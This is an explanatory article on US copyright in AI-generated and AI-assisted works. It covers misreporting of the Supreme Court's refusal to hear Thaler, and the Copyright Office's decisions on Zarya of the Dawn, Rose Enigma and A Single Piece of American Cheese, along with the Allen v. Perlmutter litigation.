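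Other writers described the denial correctly but also overstated it. Tangermann's headline, *The Supreme Court Just Dealt a Crushing Blow to "AI Artists"*, suggests a defeat for everyone who makes art with AI, although the article reports that the Court declined to hear the case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, gave a careful history of the litigation for the National Constitution Center and noted that the Court had acted "without comment", but his last sentence says the Court agreed with the government and the D.C. Circuit "by denying Thaler's appeal". Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, wrote that the Court's decision "upheld" the earlier rulings. Nelson, in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, wrote in a Syracuse University law journal that the refusal "makes clear" that AI-generated works cannot receive copyright.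 An unexplained denial cannot make the law clear, and whatever clarity there is comes from the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

ArtDependence, an art magazine, got much more wrong. Its March 3 article, *U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights* (2026), says the Court upheld the Copyright Office's decision and emphasized that "human authorship is a foundational requirement of copyright law". But the Court published no opinion. The quotation resembles the phrase "bedrock requirement", which the trial judge, Howell, used in 2023, so the magazine may have attributed a version of her words to the Supreme Court. The article also says Thaler wanted the AI to hold the copyright, but he had claimed it for himself.

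The mistake of treating the Supreme Court's refusal to review the case as a ruling also appeared outside the US and on social media. The German trade magazine W&V labeled its article *Warum KI niemals träumt* (2026) ("Why AI never dreams") a "US Supreme Court Urteil" ("US Supreme Court judgment"). Guadamuz pointed to a post by the social media account ToonHive, which had 10.5 million views and more than 215,000 likes when he wrote. Its first sentence correctly said that the Court had declined to review the case, but its second began, "The court rules that artwork needs to have a human creator".

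The error was still circulating seven months later, in October 2026. The headline of Mills (2026), *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright Claims*, is correct, but the summary shown in search and social media previews wrongly says that the Copyright Office and the Supreme Court "affirm" that only human-created content is copyrightable.

These examples are a selection, so they show what kinds of mistakes people made but not how common each one was. Guadamuz wrote that "most of the reporting" was inaccurate, but this was his impression, not a count of articles.

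### From "not reviewed" to "free to take"

People who conclude from the Court's order that all AI output is free to take are making several separate mistakes. Whether each common claim is true depends partly on whether it is about output generated wholly by AI or work that a person made with AI's help.

| Claim | Wholly AI-generated output | AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court ruled that it has no copyright | False | False |
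| It can't be copyrighted | True on the D.C. Circuit's reading of US law | False as a general rule |
| Nobody has any rights in it | Does not follow from the lack of copyright | False if a person shaped the expression |
| It is in the public domain | True in the broad sense, false in the narrow sense | False for the human author's part while the copyright lasts |
| Someone gave it to the public | False unless a person with a possible claim dedicated it | False unless the author dedicated it |

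The first claim misleads readers about what could happen next, even though Thaler lost either way. If the Supreme Court had ruled on what the Copyright Act means, every court in the country would have to follow it. Without such a ling, another appeals court could reject the D.C. Circuit's reading, and the Supreme Court might then resolve the disagreement.

The writer Cory Doctorow has a better argument for treating the denial as important. In *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, a post that SztupY (2026) republished, he called it a "massively consequential step" and wrote that the Court had "cemented the non-copyrightability of AI works in America". A reversal could have changed a great deal, and the denial removed that possibility in this case. But "cemented" is too strong, because the order left the law unchanged.

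#### A machine author becomes every use of AI

Thaler's application named a machine as the only author. The Build's *Thaler Is Dead. The AI Copyright Argument Isn't* stresses that he repeatedly waived any claim to be the author himself, so the court ruled only on pure machine authorship. The D.C. Circuit added that the human authorship requirement does not prohibit copyright in work made with AI assistance.

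Some writers assumed Thaler had used an ordinary image generator. Doctorow described him as having "prompted an image generator". Kühn (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, correctly told open-source programmers that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case did not affirm the ruling, but thought the picture came from prompts to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. According to Guadamuz, Thaler's machine generated the picture in 2012 without relying on prompts the way current systems do. Thaler said it produced images through associations within its own neural network.

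The difference matters because millions of people write prompts, and if Thaler had been one of them, his loss would seem to apply to them too. In a March 5 post, *The Supreme Court Just Made AI Art Legally Worthless*, the cartoonist Jason Chatfield (2026) concluded that it did. He wrote that people in the technology industry had been arguing that typing a prompt is like pressing a camera's shutter, and that the courts had "firmly answered" no. Neither Howell nor the D.C. Circuit answered that question. The Copyright Office considers prompts alone insufficient, but the courts did not hold this in Thaler's case.

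ArtsJournal's *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (2026) has one of the most alarming headlines but describes this limit well. It calls Thaler's the easiest of several disputes and notes that the cases about how artists actually work with AI remain unresolved. It overstates the Copyright Office's role by calling it the "sole gatekeeper", since applicants it refuses can still take their claims to court.

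#### No copyright becomes no rights

In June 2026, local newspapers' websites carried *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (Webber, 2026). The papers labeled it "provided content", so it was marketing material, not their own reporting. Its summary is more careful than its headline, because it says the Court declined to hear the case and limits the point to "purely AI-generated images". But "can't be owned" is still broader than "can't be copyrighted".

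Contracts and trade secret law, like copyright, can restrict the use of an image or text. A company that generates a product design and keeps it confidential may be able to act against an employee who leaks it, even if nobody holds a copyright in the design. These rights are usually weaker than copyright. A contract, for instance, binds only the people who agreed to it, while a copyright owner can sue a stranger.

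The marketing consultant Christopher Penn overlooked this distinction in his 2026 post *Everything You Generate With AI Is Now Public Domain*. He suggested that a performer could play the top songs from Suno, an AI music service, for money without paying royalties. He wrote that neither Suno nor the people who prompted the songs could object, regardless of Suno's terms of service, because public domain content "has no restrictions on it".

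Penn may well be right about an instrumental that nobody shaped, heard by a musician who has never used Suno. A musician with a Suno account, however, has accepted its terms and could face a claim for breaking them. Many songs also have lyrics. If a Suno user wrote them, that user has a copyright in them, and a performer cannot tell who wrote them by listening. Penn allowed an exception for output that closely follows a human-made source. That exception would cover the user's lyrics, so his advice about the top songs is unsafe even on his own account of the law.

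Penn also told readers that anything they make from an AI work is "just as uncopyrightable as the original". That is wrong too. A composer who writes an original string arrangement of an AI-generated tune has a copyright in the arrangement but not in the tune, as with an arrangement of an old folk song.

#### Uncopyrightable becomes given to the public

Chatfield summed up the case by writing that AI art "belongs to the public". The phrase is loose but defensible for wholly AI-generated art in the United States, which is in the public domain in the broad sense. It is misleading if readers take it to mean that someone donated the art, which Thaler never did.

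Doctorow had used the broad sense since the first ruling. In August 2023, during the Hollywood strikes, in which AI was a major issue, he published *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* on Pluralistic. He argued that Howell's decision was a victory for writers and actors, because a studio that replaced them with software would lose the copyright in its films, and anyone could copy or sell those films. "Public domain" is a reasonable term for what he had in mind, but "everything" is an overstatement. A studio that has people rewrite a generated script keeps a copyright in what they add, and The Decoder notes that under the Copyright Office's guidelines a film with AI-generated special effects is still protected as a whole. Studios therefore have less to fear from using AI than Doctorow suggested, although they would still lose protection for material that no human had shaped.

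In March 2026, in the Mastodon thread *Today's threads (a thread)*, a reader told Doctorow, who posts there as pluralistic, that "uncopyrightable" and "public domain" are not the same, because uncopyrightable material carries no right to be named as its author. Doctorow replied that the reader was probably thinking of moral rights, which he said don't exist in the United States. This is nearly correct, since US law gives such rights only to the makers of certain paintings, sculptures and other works of visual art. The two terms do differ, but the right to a credit doesn't distinguish them. An American novel whose copyright has expired is in the public domain, and it carries no right to a credit under US copyright law either.

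### People who announce that they will copy AI artists

By the autumn of 2026, some social media users were treating the supposed rule as permission to copy. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) wrote that he increasingly saw people reply to popular AI-generated posts by saying they would copy the work because it had no copyright.

One of Guadamuz's examples is a video by an AI artist called Antrofrog, in which a character uses an umbrella to fix a series of problems to the tune of "Smooth Operator". It went viral, and some viewers were disappointed to learn that they had enjoyed something made with AI. A small number claimed that because the character had no copyright, they could "steal" it and make it their own. Guadamuz saw similar announcements about "That's All There Is To It", a song by an artist called GAi. He does not estimate how many people copied anything.

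His first reply was that plagiarizing a machine is not much of a triumph. His legal reply is more useful. He would bet that many of these characters qualify for copyright, because their makers designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them. He does not show that Antrofrog worked this way, so whether that character qualifies is a guess. But anyone who copies the character is also guessing, and the artist will sue them if they guess wrong.

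Someone who copies the video may also face claims from people other than Antrofrog. "Smooth Operator" is an existing song, so anyone who copies the soundtrack too needs to consider the song's owners. According to Guadamuz, the original post later came down because someone claimed that one of the characters resembled theirs. If that person is right, they could also have a claim against a copier, even though the AI-generated parts have no copyright.

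The plan to "steal" the character and own it has another flaw. If the character has no copyright, copying it does not create one, so Antrofrog and everyone else could keep using it.

Guadamuz objects to the slogan that no AI work has copyright, which he considers especially doubtful for software. He points out that the cases people usually cite for it are all American, so someone copying a video in another country may be relying on the wrong law. But he does not argue that all AI output is protected. In March he had written that his own AI-generated pictures of llamas probably wouldn't qualify for copyright, and that Thaler could not stop others from copying his machine's pictures. He also thinks many AI artists do not care about copyright, because they want attention more than exclusive rights, and some let others reuse their characters.

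## Zarya of the Dawn: a comic book that is partly protected

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a short comic book with a copyright in its words but, according to the Copyright Office, none in its individual pictures. Kris Kashtanova wrote it in 2022 and made the pictures with Midjourney, a service that generates images from prompts. The D.C. Circuit mentioned the comic in *Thaler*. Unlike Thaler, who said no human had made his picture, Kashtanova claimed to be the author of the whole comic. The Office accepted part of that claim and has since applied the same division to other AI-assisted works.

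### How the registration shrank

Kashtanova applied on September 15, 2022, and the Office registered the comic the same day. The law firm Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* recounts that the application named Kashtanova as the author and did not mention AI. The Office later learned about Midjourney from Kashtanova's social media posts and press coverage. By then the comic had become famous as the first known AI-generated work to obtain a US registration, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023). On October 28 the Office warned Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless it received evidence that a human had made the work.

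Kashtanova's lawyers replied in November. Bloomberg Law's *Artist Fights for Copyright for AI-Assisted Graphic Novel* (2022) reports their main argument, that Midjourney was only an "assisting instrument", the phrase the Office had used about computers in 1966. As a fallback, they argued that the comic was a compilation because Kashtanova had selected and arranged the text and pictures.

In a letter of February 21, 2023, the Office rejected the main argument and accepted the fallback. It found that Kashtanova had written all the text without AI and had "selected, refined, cropped, positioned, framed, and arranged" the pictures to tell the story. Those choices were creative enough to satisfy *Feist*. The pictures themselves did not qualify, because the Office thought that prompts influence Midjourney's output but do not control it.

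Kashtanova had also edited the lips and mouth in one picture of Zarya, the main character. The Office called these changes "too minor and imperceptible", according to Gizmodo. It was willing to register larger edits. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Theatre Dopera Spatial*, the Office accepted in June 2023 that another Midjourney user, Jason Allen, had made registrable changes to a picture with Photoshop.

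The Office then canceled the first registration and issued a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, the new registration covers the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI-generated artwork.

Kashtanova announced that the Office had "affirmed my copyright", while Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) said that Kashtanova had "lost their registration for the full work". Both statements are accurate, but each covers only part of the result.

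One of Kashtanova's lawyers objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that, under the law, an artist must show a "modicum of creativity" but does not have to predict what a tool will produce. The U.S. Copyright Office moved toward this view in its 2025 report, writing that the issue is how much control a person has, "rather than the predictability of the outcome". It still concluded that prompts alone give too little control.

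### What a stranger may copy from the comic

Suppose an American publisher with no connection to Kashtanova wants to reuse parts of *Zarya*. The table assumes that the Office is right about the pictures and that fair use, the US exception for uses such as criticism and commentary, does not apply.

| What the publisher copies | What Kashtanova contributed | May the publisher copy it without permission? |
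|---|---|---|
| One Midjourney picture, without words | No protected expression | Yes, as far as Kashtanova's copyright is concerned |
| The dialogue | All of it | No, apart from short phrases |
| One complete page | The words and the layout | No |
| All the pictures in their original order, without words | The selection and the order | Probably not |
| The whole book | The text, the selection and the arrangement | No |

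The publisher could print a single picture of Zarya on a T-shirt, even the one with the edited lips, because the Office found those edits too slight to protect. But if Kashtanova had repainted much of another picture, copyright would protect the repainted parts, and the publisher might not be able to tell which parts those were.

Kashtanova's rights in the dialogue are the same as any other writer's. The comic begins with Zarya waking in an abandoned New York with no memories. Anyone may write a story from that premise, but the publisher may not reprint Kashtanova's sentences, and would be taking a risk by following the plot closely, scene by scene.

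A page is harder to assess once the publisher removes the words. In the February 2023 letter, the Office gave Kashtanova credit for placing the images and text on each page. But the Office generally does not register a compilation of only two or three elements, a rule it repeated in its 2025 report, because choosing so few involves too little creativity. Kashtanova would therefore have a weak claim over the layout of two wordless panels. The claim would be much stronger if the publisher took every picture in the book in the same order, because that would copy the choices Kashtanova made to tell the whole story.

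The comic's text and overall arrangement are copyrighted, while its individual pictures are in the public domain in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Neither "copyrighted" nor "public domain" accurately describes the whole comic, because Kashtanova could stop someone from reprinting the book but could not stop the T-shirt.

Rural's telephone directory also combined protected and unprotected material, but a reader could easily tell its listings from its foreword. A page of *Zarya* need not show whether a person drew the pictures.

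### The duty to disclose AI material

Less than a month after its *Zarya* decision, the U.S. Copyright Office turned its approach into general instructions in its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). Since March 16, 2023, applicants have had to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what a human contributed. They should use the form's "Material Excluded" field to exclude any AI-generated content that is "more than *de minimis*", meaning more than a trivial amount. They should not list an AI tool or its maker as an author just because they used the tool.

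The guidance includes a model claim for works like *Zarya*, and its wording closely matches that of Kashtanova's new registration. A writer who combines AI-generated pictures with original text can claim the text and the arrangement, and exclude the pictures.

Using software does not by itself trigger the duty. An artist who edits an image in Photoshop remains the author of the modified image. But the Office adds in a footnote that edits made with Photoshop's AI features need the same analysis as other AI output. An applicant who isn't sure what to exclude can simply state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will follow up.

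People who registered a work without mentioning AI material should file a supplementary registration to correct the record. If they don't, the Office may cancel the original registration. A court may also disregard a registration in an infringement suit if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known.

Excluding material from a registration does not dedicate it to the public. An artist who excludes generated pictures is following the Office's view that they have no copyright. If a court later decided that the artist had authored them, the form could be used as evidence against the artist's claim, but unlike a CC0 dedication, it contains no promise to let the public use the pictures. Kashtanova did not volunteer to exclude the pictures at first, and claimed the whole comic in the original application.

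An exclusion in the public record is useful evidence that part of a work may be free to copy. The lack of one is much less informative, because the Office receives about half a million applications a year and depends largely on what applicants disclose. It treated *Zarya* as an ordinary comic until it saw the publicity.

### *Rose Enigma*: a drawing that shows through

Kashtanova's next application, for *Rose Enigma*, tested a different way of working. Kashtanova made a pen drawing of a masked face with roses and gave it to the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. According to the Center for Art Law (2023), Kashtanova also used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective. In Morrison Foerster's *Artist Seeks Copyright of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing*, the artist's lawyers presented the AI as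 a tool for realizing Kashtanova's own mental conception.

The U.S. Copyright Office registered the picture, but limited the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is "clearly perceptible" in it. According to its 2025 report, the parts of the drawing that survived include the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova had excluded the AI's contributions, such as the realistic, three-dimensional look of the lips and roses, and the lighting and shadows.

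This limited registration is more valuable than it sounds, because anyone who copies *Rose Enigma* as a whole also copies the drawing. It would be hard to take the AI's lighting and textures without also taking the drawn lines. A stranger can still generate a different photorealistic cyborg with roses, since Kashtanova does not own that idea. But the stranger cannot put *Rose Enigma* on a T-shirt, although the publisher could do that with a picture from *Zarya*.

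Supplying an original image isn't always enough to make the output registrable. In December 2023 the Office's Review Board upheld the refusal of *Suryast*, a picture made by an AI tool that applied the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph, because it found that the applicant had too little creative control over the result. In the 2025 report, the Office distinguished the case from *Rose Enigma* because the photograph was not clearly visible in the output. The photographer presumably still has a copyright in the photograph, but that does not make the restyled picture registrable.

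### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Artists can also change a picture after the AI has generated it. The 2025 report covers ordinary edits, which are copyrightable if they are original enough, and tools that regenerate one region of an image. In an example from Midjourney's website, a user generates a lithograph of a meadow trail, selects part of it and enters a new prompt for a stream. The Office says such tools, "unlike prompts alone", can let a user control where individual elements go. Whether the result is original enough depends on the case.

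The company Invoke sells software for inpainting, which means regenerating part of an image. Its chief executive, Kent Keirsey, used the software to make *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which the Office registered on January 30, 2025. Invoke openly wanted to find out how little human work would be enough for registration. The copyright scholar William Patry writes in *Cheese and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) that Keirsey's starting prompt asked for fractured glass, faces and spaghetti hair. The software generated three images, and Keirsey chose one to develop.

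Invoke says it then repeated the inpainting process "more than 35 times" in ten minutes. Some rounds refined existing parts of the image, while others added a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) instead reports 35 elements generated with inpainting. Invoke's description supports more than 35 rounds of inpainting, but not necessarily 35 separate elements.

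The Office refused the first application in August 2024 because it thought the picture lacked human authorship. It changed its mind after Invoke sent a time-lapse video and explained what Keirsey had done. Invoke (2025) called the registration a "landmark ruling", which is an overstatement because no court has reviewed it. The company says it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves.

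Other people may therefore cut out the slice of cheese and use it elsewhere, but may not copy the whole picture. A commenter on ChatGPT Is Eating the World found it absurd that the Office treats putting the cheese on the head as human artistry but does not protect the cheese itself. The result does look odd in a single image, but the same rule applies in *Zarya*, where Kashtanova owns the copyright in the arrangement of the pictures and anyone may copy them one at a time.

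The blog's own objection, which is harder to answer, is that inpainting also uses prompts, so the Office should not treat them differently from prompts for a whole image. The blog argues that the test should be whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. The Office's distinction is still reasonable for placement, since Keirsey chose which region to change each time. That choice did not give him control over what appeared inside each region, which may be why the registration leaves out the individual parts.

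Patry considered the changes slight. He thought Invoke succeeded because its software had recorded every edit, and noted that few artists have such tools and legal help. If he is right, an artist who makes the same choices without keeping records may have the same copyright but find it much harder to prove. Anyone who wants to copy a single AI-generated picture can't rely on how it looks, because the pictures in *Zarya* may be free to copy while another that looks just as artificial may have a protected arrangement.

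### Why an edited AI image is not a "derivative work"

In copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a film of a novel, and its copyright covers only what the later author added. The U.S. Copyright Office uses this as an analogy for edited AI output, but it explains in note 134 of its 2025 report that the term does not technically apply when the starting material is wholly AI-generated.

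This is because the Copyright Act requires a derivative work to be based on "one or more preexisting works". Wholly AI-generated output is not a work of authorship, so it cannot be the preexisting work. The U.S. Copyright Office had been less exact in a footnote to its 2023 guidance, where it cited the definition of a derivative work when discussing edited AI material but did not mention this difficulty.

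Note 134 quotes congressional reports saying that, for a derivative work, the earlier work must be of a kind that copyright covers, "regardless of whether it is or was ever copyrighted". A new film of *Pride and Prejudice* is a derivative work because the novel is still a literary work, although nobody owns a copyright in it. A retouched AI image is not a derivative work, even if the artist has added as much as the filmmaker. This is good support for reserving "public domain" for works, but it does not show that the broad usage is wrong, because the note explains what counts as a derivative work and does not define the public domain.

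The distinction usually matters little in practice, because in both cases the later artist owns the additions and anyone else may use the underlying material. The problem does not arise in *Zarya*, because the Copyright Act defines a compilation as a collection of "preexisting materials" or data, which do not have to be works.

It could matter in a contract. Suppose a game studio hires a freelance illustrator to rework some AI-generated concept art, and their contract gives the studio the rights in all "derivative works" of that art. Under the statutory definition, the illustrator could argue that there were no derivative works and that the studio had acquired nothing. But a court might give the phrase the meaning the parties obviously intended. The studio could avoid the argument by writing "modifications" instead.

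The problem also disappears once the illustrator's first edits add enough original material to make the picture a work of authorship. An animated film based on the edited picture can then be an ordinary derivative work. The filmmaker would need permission to use the illustrator's additions, but not to use the underlying AI output. To use only that output, though, the filmmaker would have to find an unedited copy. Unlike *Pride and Prejudice*, which many libraries have, the original AI image may exist only on the illustrator's computer.

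## Allen v. Perlmutter: a prize-winning image made with hundreds of prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a lawsuit over whether a person who writes prompts for an image generator can be the author of the resulting picture. Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney, and in 2022 it won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen would not exclude the material Midjourney had generated, and he sued in September 2024. Unlike Thaler, who told the Office that no human had made his picture, Allen says he is the author. His case therefore raises the question of how much a user must contribute, which the courts did not reach in *Thaler*. No court appears to have answered it by early December 2026.

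### From 624 prompts to one picture

Allen entered the picture in the fair's category for digital art and digitally manipulated photography. According to BluPrint, he told the fair that he had used AI. The judges did not know this, but said afterwards that the picture would have won anyway.

Allen applied for registration on September 21, 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The Office did not publish its instructions on disclosing AI material until the following March, but it had already learned about Midjourney from national news coverage of his prize. According to the government's brief of January 16, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an examiner asked Allen for his exact prompts. He refused to reveal them and instead described the kinds of things they covered, including the subject, type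 of scene, tone, use of color, composition and style or era. He later compared revealing the prompts to explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney generated a grid of four pictures for each one. He picked one picture, used the "variations" feature to get four more that resembled it, and chose the one he found "acceptable". He enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, used Photoshop to fix flaws and improve details, and enlarged it again with a program called Gigapixel AI. The finished picture still has nearly the same figures, poses, composition and lighting as the one Midjourney produced.

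### The disclaimer Allen refused

The examiner thought Allen's edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering the picture if he limited his claim to them, which required only a short statement. Allen found the requirement "troubling" and continued to claim the whole picture. The Office refused his application and then two requests for reconsideration, the second on September 5, 2023, according to the law firm McBrayer.

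The Office found that the picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and that Allen had not excluded it. It did not rule out that he had authored part of the picture. The decision was therefore narrower than McBrayer's summary, which says the Office found the picture was not sufficiently human-authored.

The government may overstate what Allen would have gained by agreeing. The U.S. Copyright Office's lawyers told the court that the Office "would have issued" a registration for his contributions if he had complied. But in its final decision, the Office had promised only that he could file a new application and explain why his edits were creative enough. A registration limited to the Photoshop work would also have been worth little to him, since most of what people admire in the picture was there before he opened Photoshop.

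### The lawsuit

Allen filed his complaint in the federal court in Colorado on September 26, 2024. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, his first lawyer asked to leave the case in April 2025, saying Allen had been unable to pay all his legal bills, but the judge refused. That month Allen hired Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jason Allen hires Ryan Abbott in case v. Copyright Office* (2025), Allen's claim to authorship is much stronger than Thaler's because Allen was heavily involved in making his picture.

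Allen moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on August 25, 2025. The Artificial Inventor Project, which publishes filings from both of Abbott's cases, lists a September 3 supporting brief from Professor Edward Lee. The government replied in January 2026 and asked for summary judgment in its own favor. Allen responded on February 27.

### The camera and *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*

Allen mainly compares his use of Midjourney to photography. In *Burrow-Giles*, the 1884 case from which the Supreme Court later took its definition of "author", a lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. As Bomboy recounts, the company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no human author, but it lost. Allen says that Midjourney is likewise a tool and that his picture reflects his own conception.

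The government agrees that using a machine does not prevent copyright and that an author need not make the work by hand, but it disagrees with Allen about why Sarony won. The Supreme Court said that photographs could qualify for copyright so far as they represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions", and then looked at what Sarony had done. He had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Each of these choices was visible in the photograph. The government argues that Allen's general description of his prompts contains nothing equivalent.

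A more recent decision, *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), supports this reading. It carries particular weight in Colorado because it comes from the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the judge. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a photograph is protected only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about such things as pose, background and lighting, so using a camera is not enough in itself.

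Allen also cited a law review article for the claim that assistants staged the scene and operated Sarony's camera. If that is right, Sarony became an author partly by directing other people, which is close to what Allen says he did. But the Supreme Court attributed the choices to Sarony himself and did not discuss any assistants, so the history does not show that the Court approved of authorship by delegation.

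Allen also argued in his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" because it "literally won a state art competition". But the Office's objection was that most of the creativity did not come from Allen, not that the picture lacked creativity, and a prize cannot show whose creativity it was.

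### Commissioning a work and *CCNV v. Reid*

The Office prefers to compare a person who writes prompts with a person who commissions an artist. An art collector may describe a painting in general terms, reject several attempts and accept one, but the painter is still its author. The government relies on *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (*CCNV v. Reid*, 1989) for the legal rule. An organization that campaigned for homeless people had hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a sculpture of a homeless family, and both later claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court wrote that the author is generally "the party who actually creates the work", meaning the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression.

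The definition in *CCNV* is more useful than the result. The Court decided that Reid was not the organization's employee, so the sculpture was not a work made for hire. It left open whether the organization had contributed enough to be a joint author with him. The case therefore does not establish that a client who gives detailed directions is not an author.

Two appeals court decisions the government cites are closer to Allen's case. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he was not an author.

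A person can be an author without doing the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man assembled several maps and had a printing firm combine them under his detailed instructions. The appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already expressed. The government argues that Midjourney did far more than transcribe.

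All of these disputes were between people, so if the client was not the author, somebody else could be. If Allen is not the author of the Midjourney image, nobody is. This difference makes the result feel harsher and is the main weakness of the analogy. But it is not a reason to treat Allen as the author, because US law already accepts that some creations have no author, such as the living garden that Howell discussed in *Thaler*.

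### The test of control

The Copyright Office asks whether a person determined the particular figures, shapes, colors and arrangement that make up the output's expression, not just the idea behind them. Its 2023 registration guidance says that users of prompts do not "exercise ultimate creative control" over how a system interprets them. In the guidance's example, a user who requests a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare chooses the subject and style, but the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

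The U.S. Copyright Office's lawyers relied on Midjourney's documentation to show that the system worked this way. The company told users to keep prompts short and simple, and warned that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One sample prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", came with twelve pictures of green ceramic owls that differed in shape, shade and eye color. In another example, from Kashtanova's *Zarya* file, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy.

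Allen presents his 624 attempts as evidence of how much creative work he put in. The government replies that copyright does not reward effort, as *Feist* established, and that someone who controlled the result would not have needed so many attempts. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since painters and photographers also discard hundreds of attempts, sometimes because they know exactly what they want. The number of attempts would show control only if each change to the prompt had brought a corresponding change in the picture, and Allen has not shown the Office whether it did.

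Allen's refusal to reveal his prompts may therefore be the most damaging fact in the case. The owls and bunnies came from other people's prompts, most of them probably much shorter than his, so they are evidence about Midjourney but not about him. With his prompts and the 624 grids, the Office could have compared what he asked for with what he got. Allen probably cannot add the prompts now, because the court normally considers only the evidence the agency had, as it did in Thaler's case.

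The government also infers too much from its claim that a prompt of any length would have left out major elements. The claim is very likely true, but it shows only that Allen did not author everything in the picture. A detailed enough prompt might still have determined some of the expression. Allen's motion, as the government quotes it, says that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions. That position helps him against the view that prompts contribute no authorship, but it also supports the Office's request that he disclaim the rest.

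#### Why the Office's conclusion depends on the technology

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the same test when it found prompts alone insufficient. Revising a prompt many times made no difference because, the Office wrote, the final output reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*). The Office called the idea that accepting a picture makes a person its author "authorship by adoption" and rejected it.

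That finding covered only the technology available at the time. The government says in a footnote to its 2026 brief that Allen's case does not concern the models released in early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. Each time, he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. A user who tells a newer system to move one figure to the left and leave everything else alone has a better claim to have decided where that figure stands.

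### Does the Office ask more of AI users than of photographers?

Allen accuses the Office of a double standard. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarizes his argument that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result, while AI users must show a degree of precise control that the Office has never required of anyone else. A street photographer, for example, doesn't control who walks by. In his motion, Allen argues, "Accidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability."

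Allen's best legal support is *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), about mezzotint engravings of old paintings. The appeals court remarked that a copyist's bad eyesight, or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder", might produce a new variation, which the copyist could then adopt and copyright. The government answers that this remark was not necessary to the decision, and that it concerns accidents in a person's own work, such as a line an engraver makes when his hand slips. In Allen's case, the government says, Midjourney generated the entire image from random visual noise and a trained model, and he approved it afterwards. Allen conceded in his motion that picking out one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

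The Office gave a similar answer about painters in its 2025 report. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint he dripped and flung would land, but he chose the colors, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body.

The government also denies that photographers own everything in their pictures. It cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), which concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover their pose, their clothing, the things they carried or the church against a blue sky. Photographers, like AI users, can therefore claim only what they contributed.

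In practice, though, the principle affects them differently. *Harney* concerned a television re-creation of the scene, and the ruling did not let anyone reprint the photograph itself. A photographer who registers a picture of a church also does not have to disclaim the building and the sky. The government says applicants need not exclude material that is obviously not theirs, whereas the AI material in Allen's picture was "not obvious from an inspection of the deposit", the copy he had filed. That is a fair reason to require disclosure, but it does not fully answer the complaint about chance, because a hurried snapshot may owe very little to the photographer's decisions, and the Office does not ask how the photographer took it.

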